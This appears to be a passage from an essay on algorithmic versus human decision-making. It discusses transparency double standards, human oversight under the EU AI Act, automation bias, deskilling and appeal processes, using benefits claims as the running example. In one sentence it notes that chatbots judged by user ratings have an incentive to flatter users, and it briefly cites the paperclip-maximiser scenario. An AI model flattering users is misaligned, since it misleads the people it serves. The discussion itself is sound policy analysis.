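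People may demand less of human decision-makers because they think they understand them. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) tested this in *The Human Black-Box* with three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Participants read about either a person or an algorithm doing one of three jobs: a judge's assessment of whether a prisoner would reoffend, a recruiter's assessment of video interviews or a radiologist's examination of scans. They rated how well they understood the process, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely), and half had to explain it in detail first.

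| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after trying to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm assessing prisoners | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm examining scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain the decision process lowered ratings of how well participants understood both people and algorithms, but it lowered the ratings for people at least about twice as much. The gap between judge and algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. For recruiters, a gap of 0.80 remained, so people may understand recruiters slightly better than algorithms, or trying to explain may not have fully removed the illusion that they do.

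Bonezzi and colleagues think the illusion arises partly because people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does the same. In a further experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a prisoner will reoffend, and told others that people find it very difficult. Participants rated their understanding of the process before and after trying to explain it. Among those told it was easy, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was difficult, ratings fell by 0.48 for the judge and 0.91 for the algorithm, a difference that could be due to chance. In another experiment, asking participants to describe how they differed from a radiologist reduced the fall in ratings for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36. Asking how they differed from an algorithm had no measurable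 effect on the fall in ratings for the algorithm.

All these figures are people's ratings of their own understanding. Nobody checked whether their accounts of the judge were truer than their accounts of the algorithm, so the experiments can't show that the two are equally opaque. They help explain why people apply a double standard, but a rule people adopt by mistake can still be sound, and there may be better reasons for demanding more of machines. Bonezzi and colleagues leave open whether the higher standard is unwarranted.

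The experiments also raise a problem for the argument they seem to support. Its second premise relies on people accepting human reasons as sufficient. If people accept them partly because they wrongly believe they understand judges, their acceptance is poor evidence that the reasons are good enough.

### When an algorithm's workings matter

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation. One is a malfunction. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor sent the wrong angle to an automatic system, which pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor. It doesn't help them to be told, on the intentional stance, that the system "believed" the plane was climbing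 too steeply and "decided" to correct it.

Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that design can explain what people do, too. If someone with a neurological disorder shouts obscenities, the disorder explains it better than a wish to insult people. But engineers can usually learn more about how an algorithm works than anyone can about a particular brain, and can change it more easily. They conclude that we are more responsible for what algorithms decide and should by default expect more of them, though we can set that default aside if the drawbacks are too great.

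The crash is a good reason to let investigators inspect the design, but a weaker reason to send every claimant a description of it. Zerilli and colleagues were mainly concerned with what to tell the people a decision affects, so both papers can be right, each about a different audience. In a later solo paper, Zerilli also considers when deeper explanations are necessary.

The other situation involves what Günther and Kasirzadeh call proper black boxes. They imagine a network that recognises dogs in pictures by combining the colour values of individual pixels in a formula that nobody can restate in ordinary language as a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Another program might produce an approximate explanation in words, but nobody could verify that it matched what the network does. If Günther and Kasirzadeh are right, the third premise fails for such systems.

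The dog is an awkward example, though, because people can't say how they recognise dogs either. Someone may mention four legs and a tail, but she would still recognise a dog if a sofa hid them. The argument is stronger for decisions that people normally reach by explicit reasoning. An official can say which rule a claimant failed to meet. If a network makes the decision and can't identify the rule, the claimant has less to argue against.

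Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, without developing the point, that people have a right to privacy and machines don't. An office may record every step of a system's calculation, but it would wrong an official by recording her every hesitation. This justifies treating the two differently, but not a manufacturer's secrecy about its algorithm. An American court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison, partly based on a risk score. He appealed because the company's ownership of the algorithm prevented him from learning how it had rated him.

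### Whether equal opacity is good enough

Machines can be as transparent as people and still not be transparent enough. An inspector should not pass a dirty restaurant kitchen because another is equally dirty. Perhaps the official's two-line refusal letter is also inadequate, in which case we should require more transparency from both people and machines.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, objects to the inference on different grounds. He thinks that the hidden processes of opaque AI systems are more dangerous than those of people, even if the systems are just as transparent. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and have different goals, so they may fail in ways that nobody has seen before. His extreme example, taken from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity,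 is a system that turns the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would choose to do. His more ordinary example is discrimination. He argues that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, while a system may discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect.

Hill is too generous to people when he calls their hidden processes safe, since leaders with ordinary human minds have started wars. He also compares people and machines as whole classes, but individual cases can differ. For example, a points table that an office has used unchanged for 30 years is more stable and uniform than the hundred officials who apply it. Unfamiliar failures are still a serious concern, because offices build their safeguards around mistakes they know. A supervisor who knows that tired officials skim long files may not know that a system treats a blank box as a zero.

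This concern is about novelty, so it applies to people too. Hill says that if new kinds of human appeared who changed as fast and varied as much as AI systems, we should not entrust decisions to them either, so he denies that his higher standard is a double standard. Offices already use similar caution when a senior colleague checks a trainee's decisions for the first year. By the same principle, a new system needs a trial period, and so does each major update, because the new version may make different mistakes. Hill also warns that a fluent explanation can hide a strange process, so explanations alone would be a poor substitute for a trial.

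### Opaque experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, thinks that both sides are wrong to compare AI with ordinary people, who can usually explain themselves to others. A specialist often can't explain her reasoning to a patient, who would need years of medical training to follow it. Patients still act reasonably when they rely on her, and Ross attributes this to social safeguards. Professional bodies test experts, award credentials and can withdraw them, as when a doctor loses her licence. Many independently trained experts also work on the same questions, and their agreement is an imperfect sign that they are right.

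On this view, people want transparency mainly because it helps them decide what to trust, and other safeguards might do the same job. Ross would allow opaque AI in serious matters only if no transparent process could do the task equally well, judged on both accuracy and fairness, and if the benefits outweighed both the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task at all. She recognises that this would rule out many systems already in use. She cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wrote in 2019 that she had yet to find a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box. But Ross insists that refusing to use an opaque system can also do harm, for instance when it could have improved food production or forecasts of extreme weather.

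One weakness of the comparison is that a deep network may be opaque even to its makers, whereas a specialist's reasoning is opaque to her patient but not to other specialists, who can read her notes and point out what she has overlooked. The network's examiners have to judge it almost entirely by results, so they depend more on the safeguards that AI lacks. Ross admits that medical licensing earned its reputation over a long history, while AI's history is short and chequered. She suggests that an epoch, one pass of a network through its training data, might stand in for the passage of time. This seems wrong because years of practice test experts on new patients, and another epoch only repeats old data.

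Her other proposal, to build several systems with different designs and data and see whether they agree, is more promising. But their agreement would mean less if they were all trained on records left by the same officials.

### Reach and answerability

A fault that spoils 2 per cent of decisions harms six claimants a year if one official decides 300 claims, and 600 if a system decides 30,000. It is therefore worth spending far more to find the system's fault. Zerilli and colleagues reply that some people's decisions also affect many others. A national supreme court's ruling binds everyone in a similar position, and a leader who sends soldiers to war affects them, their families and the whole country. They conclude that the standard should depend on the stakes.

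That seems right, but in practice it supports stricter treatment of many machines. A system that decides every claim in the country is more like the supreme court, which publishes its reasoning, than like the official it replaced. Yet Zerilli and colleagues themselves report that government agencies often buy such systems as a routine operational matter, without asking a minister. By the same principle, a guidance manual that every official follows deserves as much testing as the software.

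Answerability is a separate problem, because a machine, unlike an official, doesn't risk dismissal or disgrace for bad mistakes. Zerilli and colleagues reply that people need these threats only because temptation can lead them astray. They argue that a machine has no temptations, so sanctions merely bring people up to its standard.

This overlooks the people behind the machine. A supplier may want to finish cheaply and an agency may want to cut its spending, and either motive can affect what the system does. Developers who judge chatbots by users' ratings, as described earlier, have a reason to keep them flattering. Sanctions also do more than deter. If an office wrongly stops a man's benefit, someone has to answer to him for the mistake and correct it. No machine can do this, so every system that makes such decisions needs a person or body responsible for it, with the power to change it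 or switch it off. A committee needs the same remedy when it spreads responsibility so thinly that no member feels answerable. This ground therefore concerns how an institution assigns responsibility, and does not require the machine to be more accurate or more transparent than a person.

### Whether anyone is owed a human decision

A claimant might object to a system even if it were as accurate as an official, gave equally good explanations and had the same manager answering for it. He could say that someone who takes away his income ought to have considered him, and that only a person can grasp what losing it would mean.

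The objection also applies to some human decisions. An official who signs forty refusals without reading them has not considered the claimants, so if claimants are owed consideration, a human signature is not enough. But if consideration requires understanding what it is like to be short of food, an attentive official can provide it and a present-day scoring system can't. This ground for a higher standard depends more directly than any other on the decision-maker being a machine.

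How much it matters that a person considers the case depends on the decision. When a judge sentences someone, she blames him on behalf of the community and may show mercy, and it is hard to see how a formula could do either. When an office checks whether a woman has paid enough years of contributions, there is little to consider beyond the arithmetic. Between these cases, human consideration can conflict with accuracy. If a system wrongly refuses half as many claims as officials do, an office that insists on human decisions for everyone will leave some people without money so that others can feel that someone considered them. It would be better to let each claimant choose, provided he knows how often officials and the system are wrong.

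### Half the errors, but on one group

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 people who all qualify for a benefit, 1,000 came from abroad and have short medical records, which the system misreads.

| Claimants | Officials wrongly refuse | System wrongly refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from abroad | 200 (20%) | 600 (60%) |
| 9,000 others | 1,800 (20%) | 400 (4%) |
| All 10,000 | 2,000 (20%) | 1,000 (10%) |

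The system halves the number of wrongful refusals overall, but it wrongly refuses 600 people from abroad, 400 more than officials would. Among other claimants, it wrongly refuses 1,400 fewer. Applying again wouldn't help those 600 much, because the system would produce the same result from the same file. If officials decided the claims, they would wrongly refuse 200 people from abroad, and a second official would correct 160 of those mistakes if the officials' errors were independent.

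We can test whether the objection is to machines by replacing the system with a brilliant human assessor who gets exactly the same results. Her manager would send files from abroad to someone else, even though her overall average was excellent. The office can do the same with the system. If officials take the thousand claims from abroad and the system takes the rest, wrongful refusals fall to 600. If the office doesn't record where people come from, it can send every claim with a short medical record to an official.

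The choice is harder if the office can't divide the work, perhaps because it has too few officials left. The system still makes fewer errors overall, but the claimants from abroad can object that the office is knowingly putting them at greater risk of error so that everyone else's risk falls. In my example their risk triples, which seems too much to impose without at least an independent review of each refusal. Somebody who cares only about the total number of errors will disagree, but she will have to say the same about the brilliant assessor.

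Individual officials may also be unfair even though their average error rate is 20 per cent in both groups. Some may refuse most claimants from abroad while others refuse hardly any. The office discovered the system's pattern by counting errors separately for each group, and it should count each official's errors the same way.

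## Human oversight of automated decisions

An office that counts its system's errors group by group learns about them only after the decision letters have gone out. Many laws therefore require human oversight, which means assigning a person to monitor an automated system and to correct or stop it. In the benefits office, an official might read each refusal before it goes to the claimant. This helps claimants only if she can recognise a bad refusal and stop it.

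### What an overseer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs the causal power to change what the system does or what follows from it, and epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to recognise and avert a risk. She also needs the self-control to choose and carry out any action open to her, and fitting intentions, which here means wanting to reduce the risk.

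A person appointed to review automated decisions may still lack causal power, epistemic access or self-control. If the software sends out every refusal at midnight, whether or not the reviewer has objected, she has no causal power, only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work. If her screen shows the score but not the medical letters, she lacks epistemic access. She may lack self-control through no fault of her own, because she is exhausted or the work is too dull. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) therefore recommends giving overseers stimulating work and some autonomy.

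An obvious case of unfitting intentions is a racist who overrules a university admissions system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly. Conflicting duties are probably more common. A recruiter who must both hire the best candidates and correct a hiring system's unfairness may neglect the second task if it means interviewing people who look weaker on paper. An official with a target for clearing files has a similar conflict.

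Accountability can strengthen or weaken human oversight. An official who has to explain her overrides may read the files more carefully. But Sterz and colleagues point out that she may let a bad recommendation stand if she must report every override and doubts she could justify this one. An office could reduce this risk by also asking her to justify a random sample of the recommendations she accepts.

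On their account, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An official who signs refusals she can neither check nor stop is therefore not responsible for them. People in her position also seem to feel less involved. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice before a drone crashed felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

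The four conditions apply equally to a senior official who countersigns a trainee's decisions. Sterz and colleagues deliberately didn't specify how much power or knowledge is enough. A factory robot may need a stop button, while an admissions committee may only need to be free to disregard a ranking. But an office can't tell from the definition whether its officials qualify. An official with the whole file, an override button and good intentions may still miss most of the system's mistakes.

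### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for hiring people, assessing their creditworthiness and deciding whether they qualify for public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

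These requirements mostly concern epistemic access and causal power. The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output and neglect contrary evidence. An official shows this bias if she refuses a claim on the system's advice although a letter in the file contradicts that advice. She may also show it by failing to act, for instance by missing a forged letter because the system raised no alarm.

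Sterz and colleagues note that automation bias is especially likely when a system is reliable, because it is then rational for people to focus on other work. If the system is right on 98 claims in 100, an official who checks 300 claims a year will see only about six errors. After months in which nothing seems to go wrong, she may develop what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

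In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say that naming a particular cognitive bias is new for a regulatory law, and they doubt that authorities can easily enforce the duty. One problem is that the Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, in a way that doesn't match the causes of the bias. For example, a provider might put a clear warning on every screen, but officials at a benefits office would still over-rely on the system if the office gave each of them forty files to clear before lunch. The Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but even competent overseers can be given too many files.

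It is also hard to prove that automation bias occurred. If an official signs a wrongful refusal, a court can't see whether she neglected the contrary evidence or weighed it and agreed with the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* adds that for many decisions the unbiased outcome will be difficult or impossible to identify. Two recruiters may prefer different candidates without either being biased. And since the provider's duty is to make awareness of the bias possible, an official's over-reliance on the system after reading the warning does not prove that the provider broke the law.

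An authority could get better evidence of automation bias from many decisions than from one. It could ask an office to give officials old claims, each with a letter clearly establishing that the claimant qualifies, and to mark a random half of them with a recommendation to refuse. If officials refused many more of the marked claims, they would be showing automation bias, because they would be neglecting evidence against the recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the harmonised standards, the technical specifications companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act, should refer to the latest research on automation bias.

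Authorities can't enforce Article 14 yet. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to uses such as hiring, lending and benefits from 2 August 2026. Days earlier, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms the move to 2027 and 2028.

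### A fair system and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Beforehand, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants. They solved as many sums as they could in five minutes, and they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

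The researchers trained AI systems to predict the applicants' results from their personal details. The "fair" version ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" version used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with grades from one version. The researchers told those who received grades which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

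Participants were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one, and they rarely followed either. Even when one applicant led by two grades, the largest possible gap, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The Centre's summaries give different impressions of this result. *Fair decision-making* (EU Policy Lab, 2024) reports that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025) reports that they were just as likely to follow the AI whether or not it was fair. Both are accurate, but the second could easily lead readers to conclude that the overseers did what the AI recommended. The published paper describes their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

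The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), gives the average results for the applicants whom participants chose and for those the AI recommended.

| Participants and AI version | Applicants they chose | Applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, no AI (points repaid) | 109.1 | – |
| Banking, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
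| Banking, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Human resources, no AI (sums solved) | 59.1 | – |
| Human resources, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Human resources, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Participants without AI did about as well as chance, and those with AI did no better. The last column may overstate the AI's performance, because the researchers did not test it on a separate set of applicants.

The advice still affected whom participants chose, even though they followed it so little. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair version, they no longer favoured women. With the generic version, they favoured men and chose Italians less often. According to the full report, male participants switched to favouring men, while the effect on female participants was weaker. The professionals therefore passed on some of the AI's discrimination while ignoring most of its useful advice.

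Participants also had little insight into what they were doing. They rated the generic version as just as fair as the fair one, and how much they said they relied on the AI did not predict how much they followed it. An office would therefore learn little by asking its overseers whether they were resisting a discriminatory system.

These results leave open whether oversight can prevent discrimination, because nobody had asked the participants to prevent it. They were choosing applicants for money, and most would have earned more by following the discriminatory version, so they had the kind of conflicting duties that Sterz and colleagues describe. They also had no information about the applicants that the AI lacked, and hiring experience is little help in guessing how fast a stranger can add numbers. But the researchers warned professionals about the system and left the decision to them, much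 as many employers would, and this did not prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They asked for more guidance on when to override an AI, which the experiment had not given them.

### Green's two charges

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen emphasise that people must have discretion to depart from an algorithm's recommendations. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, without defining it precisely.

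Green first argues that people can't do what these policies expect of them. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign off on each one. When people have discretion, they often use it badly. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. In Detroit, police arrested a man solely because of a match that was clearly wrong. Judges make the opposite mistake when they override good advice, as most of those in the bail study did.

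The policies that call for meaningful involvement suggest that reviewers should be free to disagree with the algorithm, should understand how it works, and should consider all the relevant information instead of depending on the algorithm. Green replies that judges and many other officials are already free to disagree, and that this usually hasn't improved their decisions. He thinks the other two requirements are either unlikely to help or extremely hard to meet.

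The second charge is that requiring oversight lends legitimacy to faulty algorithms. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of a risk score in Eric Loomis's sentencing because judges have discretion over how to use it. Northpointe, which developed the score, acknowledged that it could make mistakes and said that staff should be encouraged to override it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the department responsible for a child-welfare screening tool said that the tool produced few if any unintended harms because workers were willing to use their own discretion. All three treated human involvement as a reason to accept an imperfect tool. Green argues that when a mistake gets through, the agency and the supplier can blame the person overseeing the tool. On Sterz and colleagues' account, that person isn't responsible if she lacked the power or knowledge to prevent the mistake.

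Green's evidence for the first charge comes largely from studies of accuracy, but an overseer can make decisions less accurate while still reducing harm. Suppose an official reviews the system's refusals and reverses 10 wrongful ones and 20 correct ones, a net increase of 10 mistakes. If a wrongful refusal does five units of harm and a wrongful payment does one, she has prevented 50 units and caused 20. Whether this is good oversight depends on what she is there to prevent, which many policies don't specify.

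The second charge holds even if some overseers are good at the job, because a policy gives false reassurance whenever it lets an agency rely on overseers without finding out which errors they catch. This applies to human decisions too, since a manager's signature on an official's refusal may reassure the claimant even if the manager never opened the file. Green proposes making institutions, rather than individual reviewers, answerable for whether an algorithm is fit to use, without abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms altogether.

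### Testing overseers before relying on them

Oversight sometimes works. The child-welfare screeners described earlier, who resisted faulty risk scores, had both causal power and epistemic access. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the AI Act should require tests of human oversight. It mentions people who took control when their self-driving car was heading for danger, but it also reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Nobody can tell in advance whether an office's own overseers will correct a system's errors, so it makes sense to test them before relying on them. Green, too, wants agencies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works.

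The benefits office could give its officials test claims, some with a wrong recommendation attached, and count how many wrong recommendations they catch and how many right ones they reverse. Errors should be as rare in the test as in practice. If half the test claims contain one, officials will start to expect errors and read more carefully than usual.

Testing whether officials catch an automated system's errors takes many files. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong and the test files have the same error rate, the office needs 1,500 files to include 30 errors. An official who decides 300 claims a year would need five years to decide that many, but a hundred officials could do 15 each. That would measure how well the group catches errors, but not which officials are good at it. If they caught only six of the 30, the office would know not to rely on them to catch errors. Even a good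 result would apply only to the kinds of error included in the test.

An office could direct officials to the doubtful decisions instead of asking them to watch every one. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, a method in which the system gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. In some tasks, people who chose from such a set were more accurate than people who could give any answer.

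For a benefits claim, the possible answers are "pay" and "refuse". The system would produce a set of the answers it couldn't rule out, and an official would decide whenever the set contained both. She would then spend her time on claims where her judgement might matter, but she would never see the system's most confident mistakes. If the sets contain the right answer 95 per cent of the time, up to 50 claims in 1,000 will have a set that omits it. With only two possible answers, such a set usually contains just the wrong one, so the system would decide the claim wrongly without an official reviewing it. The office would still need to check some of the decisions that the system made alone.

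### Loss of skill

An official who passes the test this year may fail it in five years if she has stopped assessing claims herself. Green cites a 1983 paper in which Lisanne Bainbridge warned that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken people's skills. Much of the recent debate concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals now use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen during the examination.

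*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI. In that 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

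This was an observational study that did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the AI may not have caused the decline. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have been less likely to have adenomas, and detection may have varied with the season or been falling already. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences and still found lower detection after exposure to AI, but could adjust only for what they had measured. The study was also limited to one country, and three months is too short to show whether such a loss grows or fades.

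A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across. The rate for the six experienced doctors was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate at the end differed measurably from its rate at the start.

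Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also not have relied on the AI enough to lose much skill, since it hadn't measurably improved their detection. The Norwegian trial wasn't randomised either. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could have hidden a loss of skill, and with so few doctors a modest loss could easily have gone unnoticed.

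The Polish study is closer to the situation in the benefits office, because an official who oversees a system usually continues to work with it. Her task is different from a doctor's, though, and neither study tested whether people became worse at catching an AI's mistakes. An office can guard against this with little extra work by hiding the score on some claims until the official has recorded her own decision. If she then sees the score before the letter goes out, the claimant still benefits from both her judgement and the score. Experienced assessors could check a sample of these first decisions each year to see whether her judgement is getting worse.

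## Appeal, burden of proof and the right to contest a decision

An official who oversees a scoring system can stop a wrongful refusal only before it is sent. After that, the claimant has to object. He may know something that nobody in the office does, such as that the medical letter in his file is about another man with the same surname. But he also has to find out that the letter affected the decision, get somebody to review it, and produce whatever proof the law requires.

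### What appeals find and what they miss

Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, explains why spending money on appeals may be better than spending it on more careful first decisions. People who lose a case often know whether the decision was mistaken. If those who were wronged appeal more often than the others, the higher tribunal can correct mistakes cheaply, because it reconsiders only a small group of cases in which mistakes are more common. On this account, it also makes sense to let the losing party start the appeal rather than have the tribunal choose which decisions to reopen.

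Suppose an office refuses 10,000 claims, 1,000 of them wrongly. Of the people wrongly refused, 20 per cent appeal, compared with 5 per cent of those rightly refused. Reviewers reverse 80 per cent of the wrong refusals they see and 4 per cent of the correct ones.

| Refusals | Number | Appealed | Reversed | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 1,000 | 200 | 160 | 840 |
| Right | 9,000 | 450 | 18 | 8,982 |
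| All | 10,000 | 650 | 178 | 9,822 |

About 31 per cent of the appeals concern wrong refusals, while only 10 per cent of all refusals are wrong. If the reviewers had picked 650 refusals at random, they would have corrected about 52 mistakes instead of 160. Appeal is therefore an efficient way to find errors, but it leaves 840 wrong refusals in place, 800 of which never reached a reviewer.

The office can't work out this total from its appeal statistics, which show only that 650 people appealed and 27 per cent of them won. An office with 3,000 wrong refusals would report the same figures if 200 of the people it wrongly refused and 450 of those it rightly refused appealed. In that case, 2,840 wrong refusals would stand. To tell which situation it is in, an office has to examine a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

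In Shavell's model only people with good grounds appeal, and the example shows how that could happen. If the benefit is worth £5,000, an appeal is worth £4,000 on average to a wrongly refused claimant and only £200 to a rightly refused one. If appealing cost £500 in fees and trouble, only the first would have reason to appeal. But this works only if claimants know which group they are in and can afford the £500. In 2013 the British government introduced fees of up to £1,200 for taking a case to an employment tribunal, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. When the Supreme Court struck down the fees in 2017, it noted that a smaller share of claims had succeeded since they were introduced. The fees had evidently kept out many people with good cases.

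Edward Schwartz's *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* questioned another part of the model. Shavell (1996) wrote in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* that the dispute was mainly about his assumption that appeal judges consider only what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. If only wronged people appealed and the judges knew it, they could allow every appeal without reading it, but then people who had not been wronged would appeal too. This problem is much less severe in real tribunals, since many appellants have no case. Tribunals still do well to ignore the fact of the appeal, because a claimant's persistence may depend more on his health or education than on the merits of his case.

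Appeals may also improve decisions that nobody challenges. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal discourages adjudicators from straying too far from what society wants of them. To the extent that they decide in ways that forestall appeals, this benefit costs almost nothing. Appeals could also make decisions worse, if an official takes less care because she expects a tribunal to catch her mistakes. A scoring system doesn't respond to the threat of an appeal, so it will improve only if losing appeals matters to the people who maintain it.

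### Few appeals and many reversals

American health insurance has unusually complete figures on denials and appeals. Medicare Advantage plans, which are private but largely government-funded, cover older and disabled people and require doctors to get approval before some treatments. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7 per cent. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly overturned the denial in 80.7 per cent of those appeals.

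That makes about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while roughly 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If Shavell is right about who appeals, the unchallenged denials should be wrong less often than the appealed ones, four in five of which were reversed. A reversal doesn't prove that the insurer misjudged the original request, because the doctor may have sent in a missing test result with the appeal. If each reversal did correct a mistaken denial, at least 9 per cent of all denials were mistaken, but we can't tell from the appeal figures how many more were.

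More people have begun to appeal denials. According to KFF, the share who appealed was 7.5 per cent in 2019, so most patients still accept a denial, even though those who contest one usually win something. Some of those who accept have probably found another treatment, and others were probably too ill to argue.

The figures for 2025 come from a different source, the metrics that 14 companies had to publish under a new federal rule, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers. In these data, insurers reversed 67 per cent of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47 per cent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans sold on the public insurance marketplaces, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. The drop from 80.7 to 67 per cent may only reflect the change of source. The lower rates in the other two markets do not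 necessarily mean that insurers there made better decisions, since they may have been harder to persuade.

### How far a reviewer should defer

The number of mistakes an appeal corrects depends partly on the standard of review, which determines how much a reviewing body defers to the original decision. In a fresh (*de novo*) review, a tribunal decides the claim as if nobody had decided it before. In a deferential review, it leaves the decision alone unless the official was clearly wrong or acted unreasonably, even if the tribunal would have decided differently.

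Fresh review can make decisions less accurate, even though it sounds better for claimants. Suppose an official who has met the claimants decides 80 claims in 100 correctly, while a reviewer who has only the papers would get 70 right. If the reviewer's answer always replaces the official's, the number of correct decisions falls to 70. But suppose the reviewer is sure the official is wrong in ten cases, and is right about eight of them. If she may reverse only those ten, the number rises to 86. A reviewing judge may be right more often than the official about what the benefit rules mean, and in that case she should decide that question afresh. American appeal courts follow roughly this pattern. They usually defer to trial judges on the facts, because the trial judges saw the witnesses, and decide questions of law for themselves.

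Appeal statistics are even harder to interpret when reviewers defer to the office. If reviewers in the earlier example corrected only 20 per cent of the wrong refusals and reversed 1 per cent of the right ones, about 7 per cent of appeals would succeed. The office might cite this low rate as proof that its refusals are sound, though 960 wrong ones would now stand. A fresh review could have the same result if the tribunal used the office's defective manual or scoring system.

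For 40 years American courts also deferred to federal agencies on some questions of law. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), if a statute was ambiguous, a court had to accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency, even if the judges preferred another. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, though Congress can still give an agency some discretion. They may also give weight to the agency's view under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how valid its reasoning is, whether it has been consistent, and whatever else gives the view "power to persuade".

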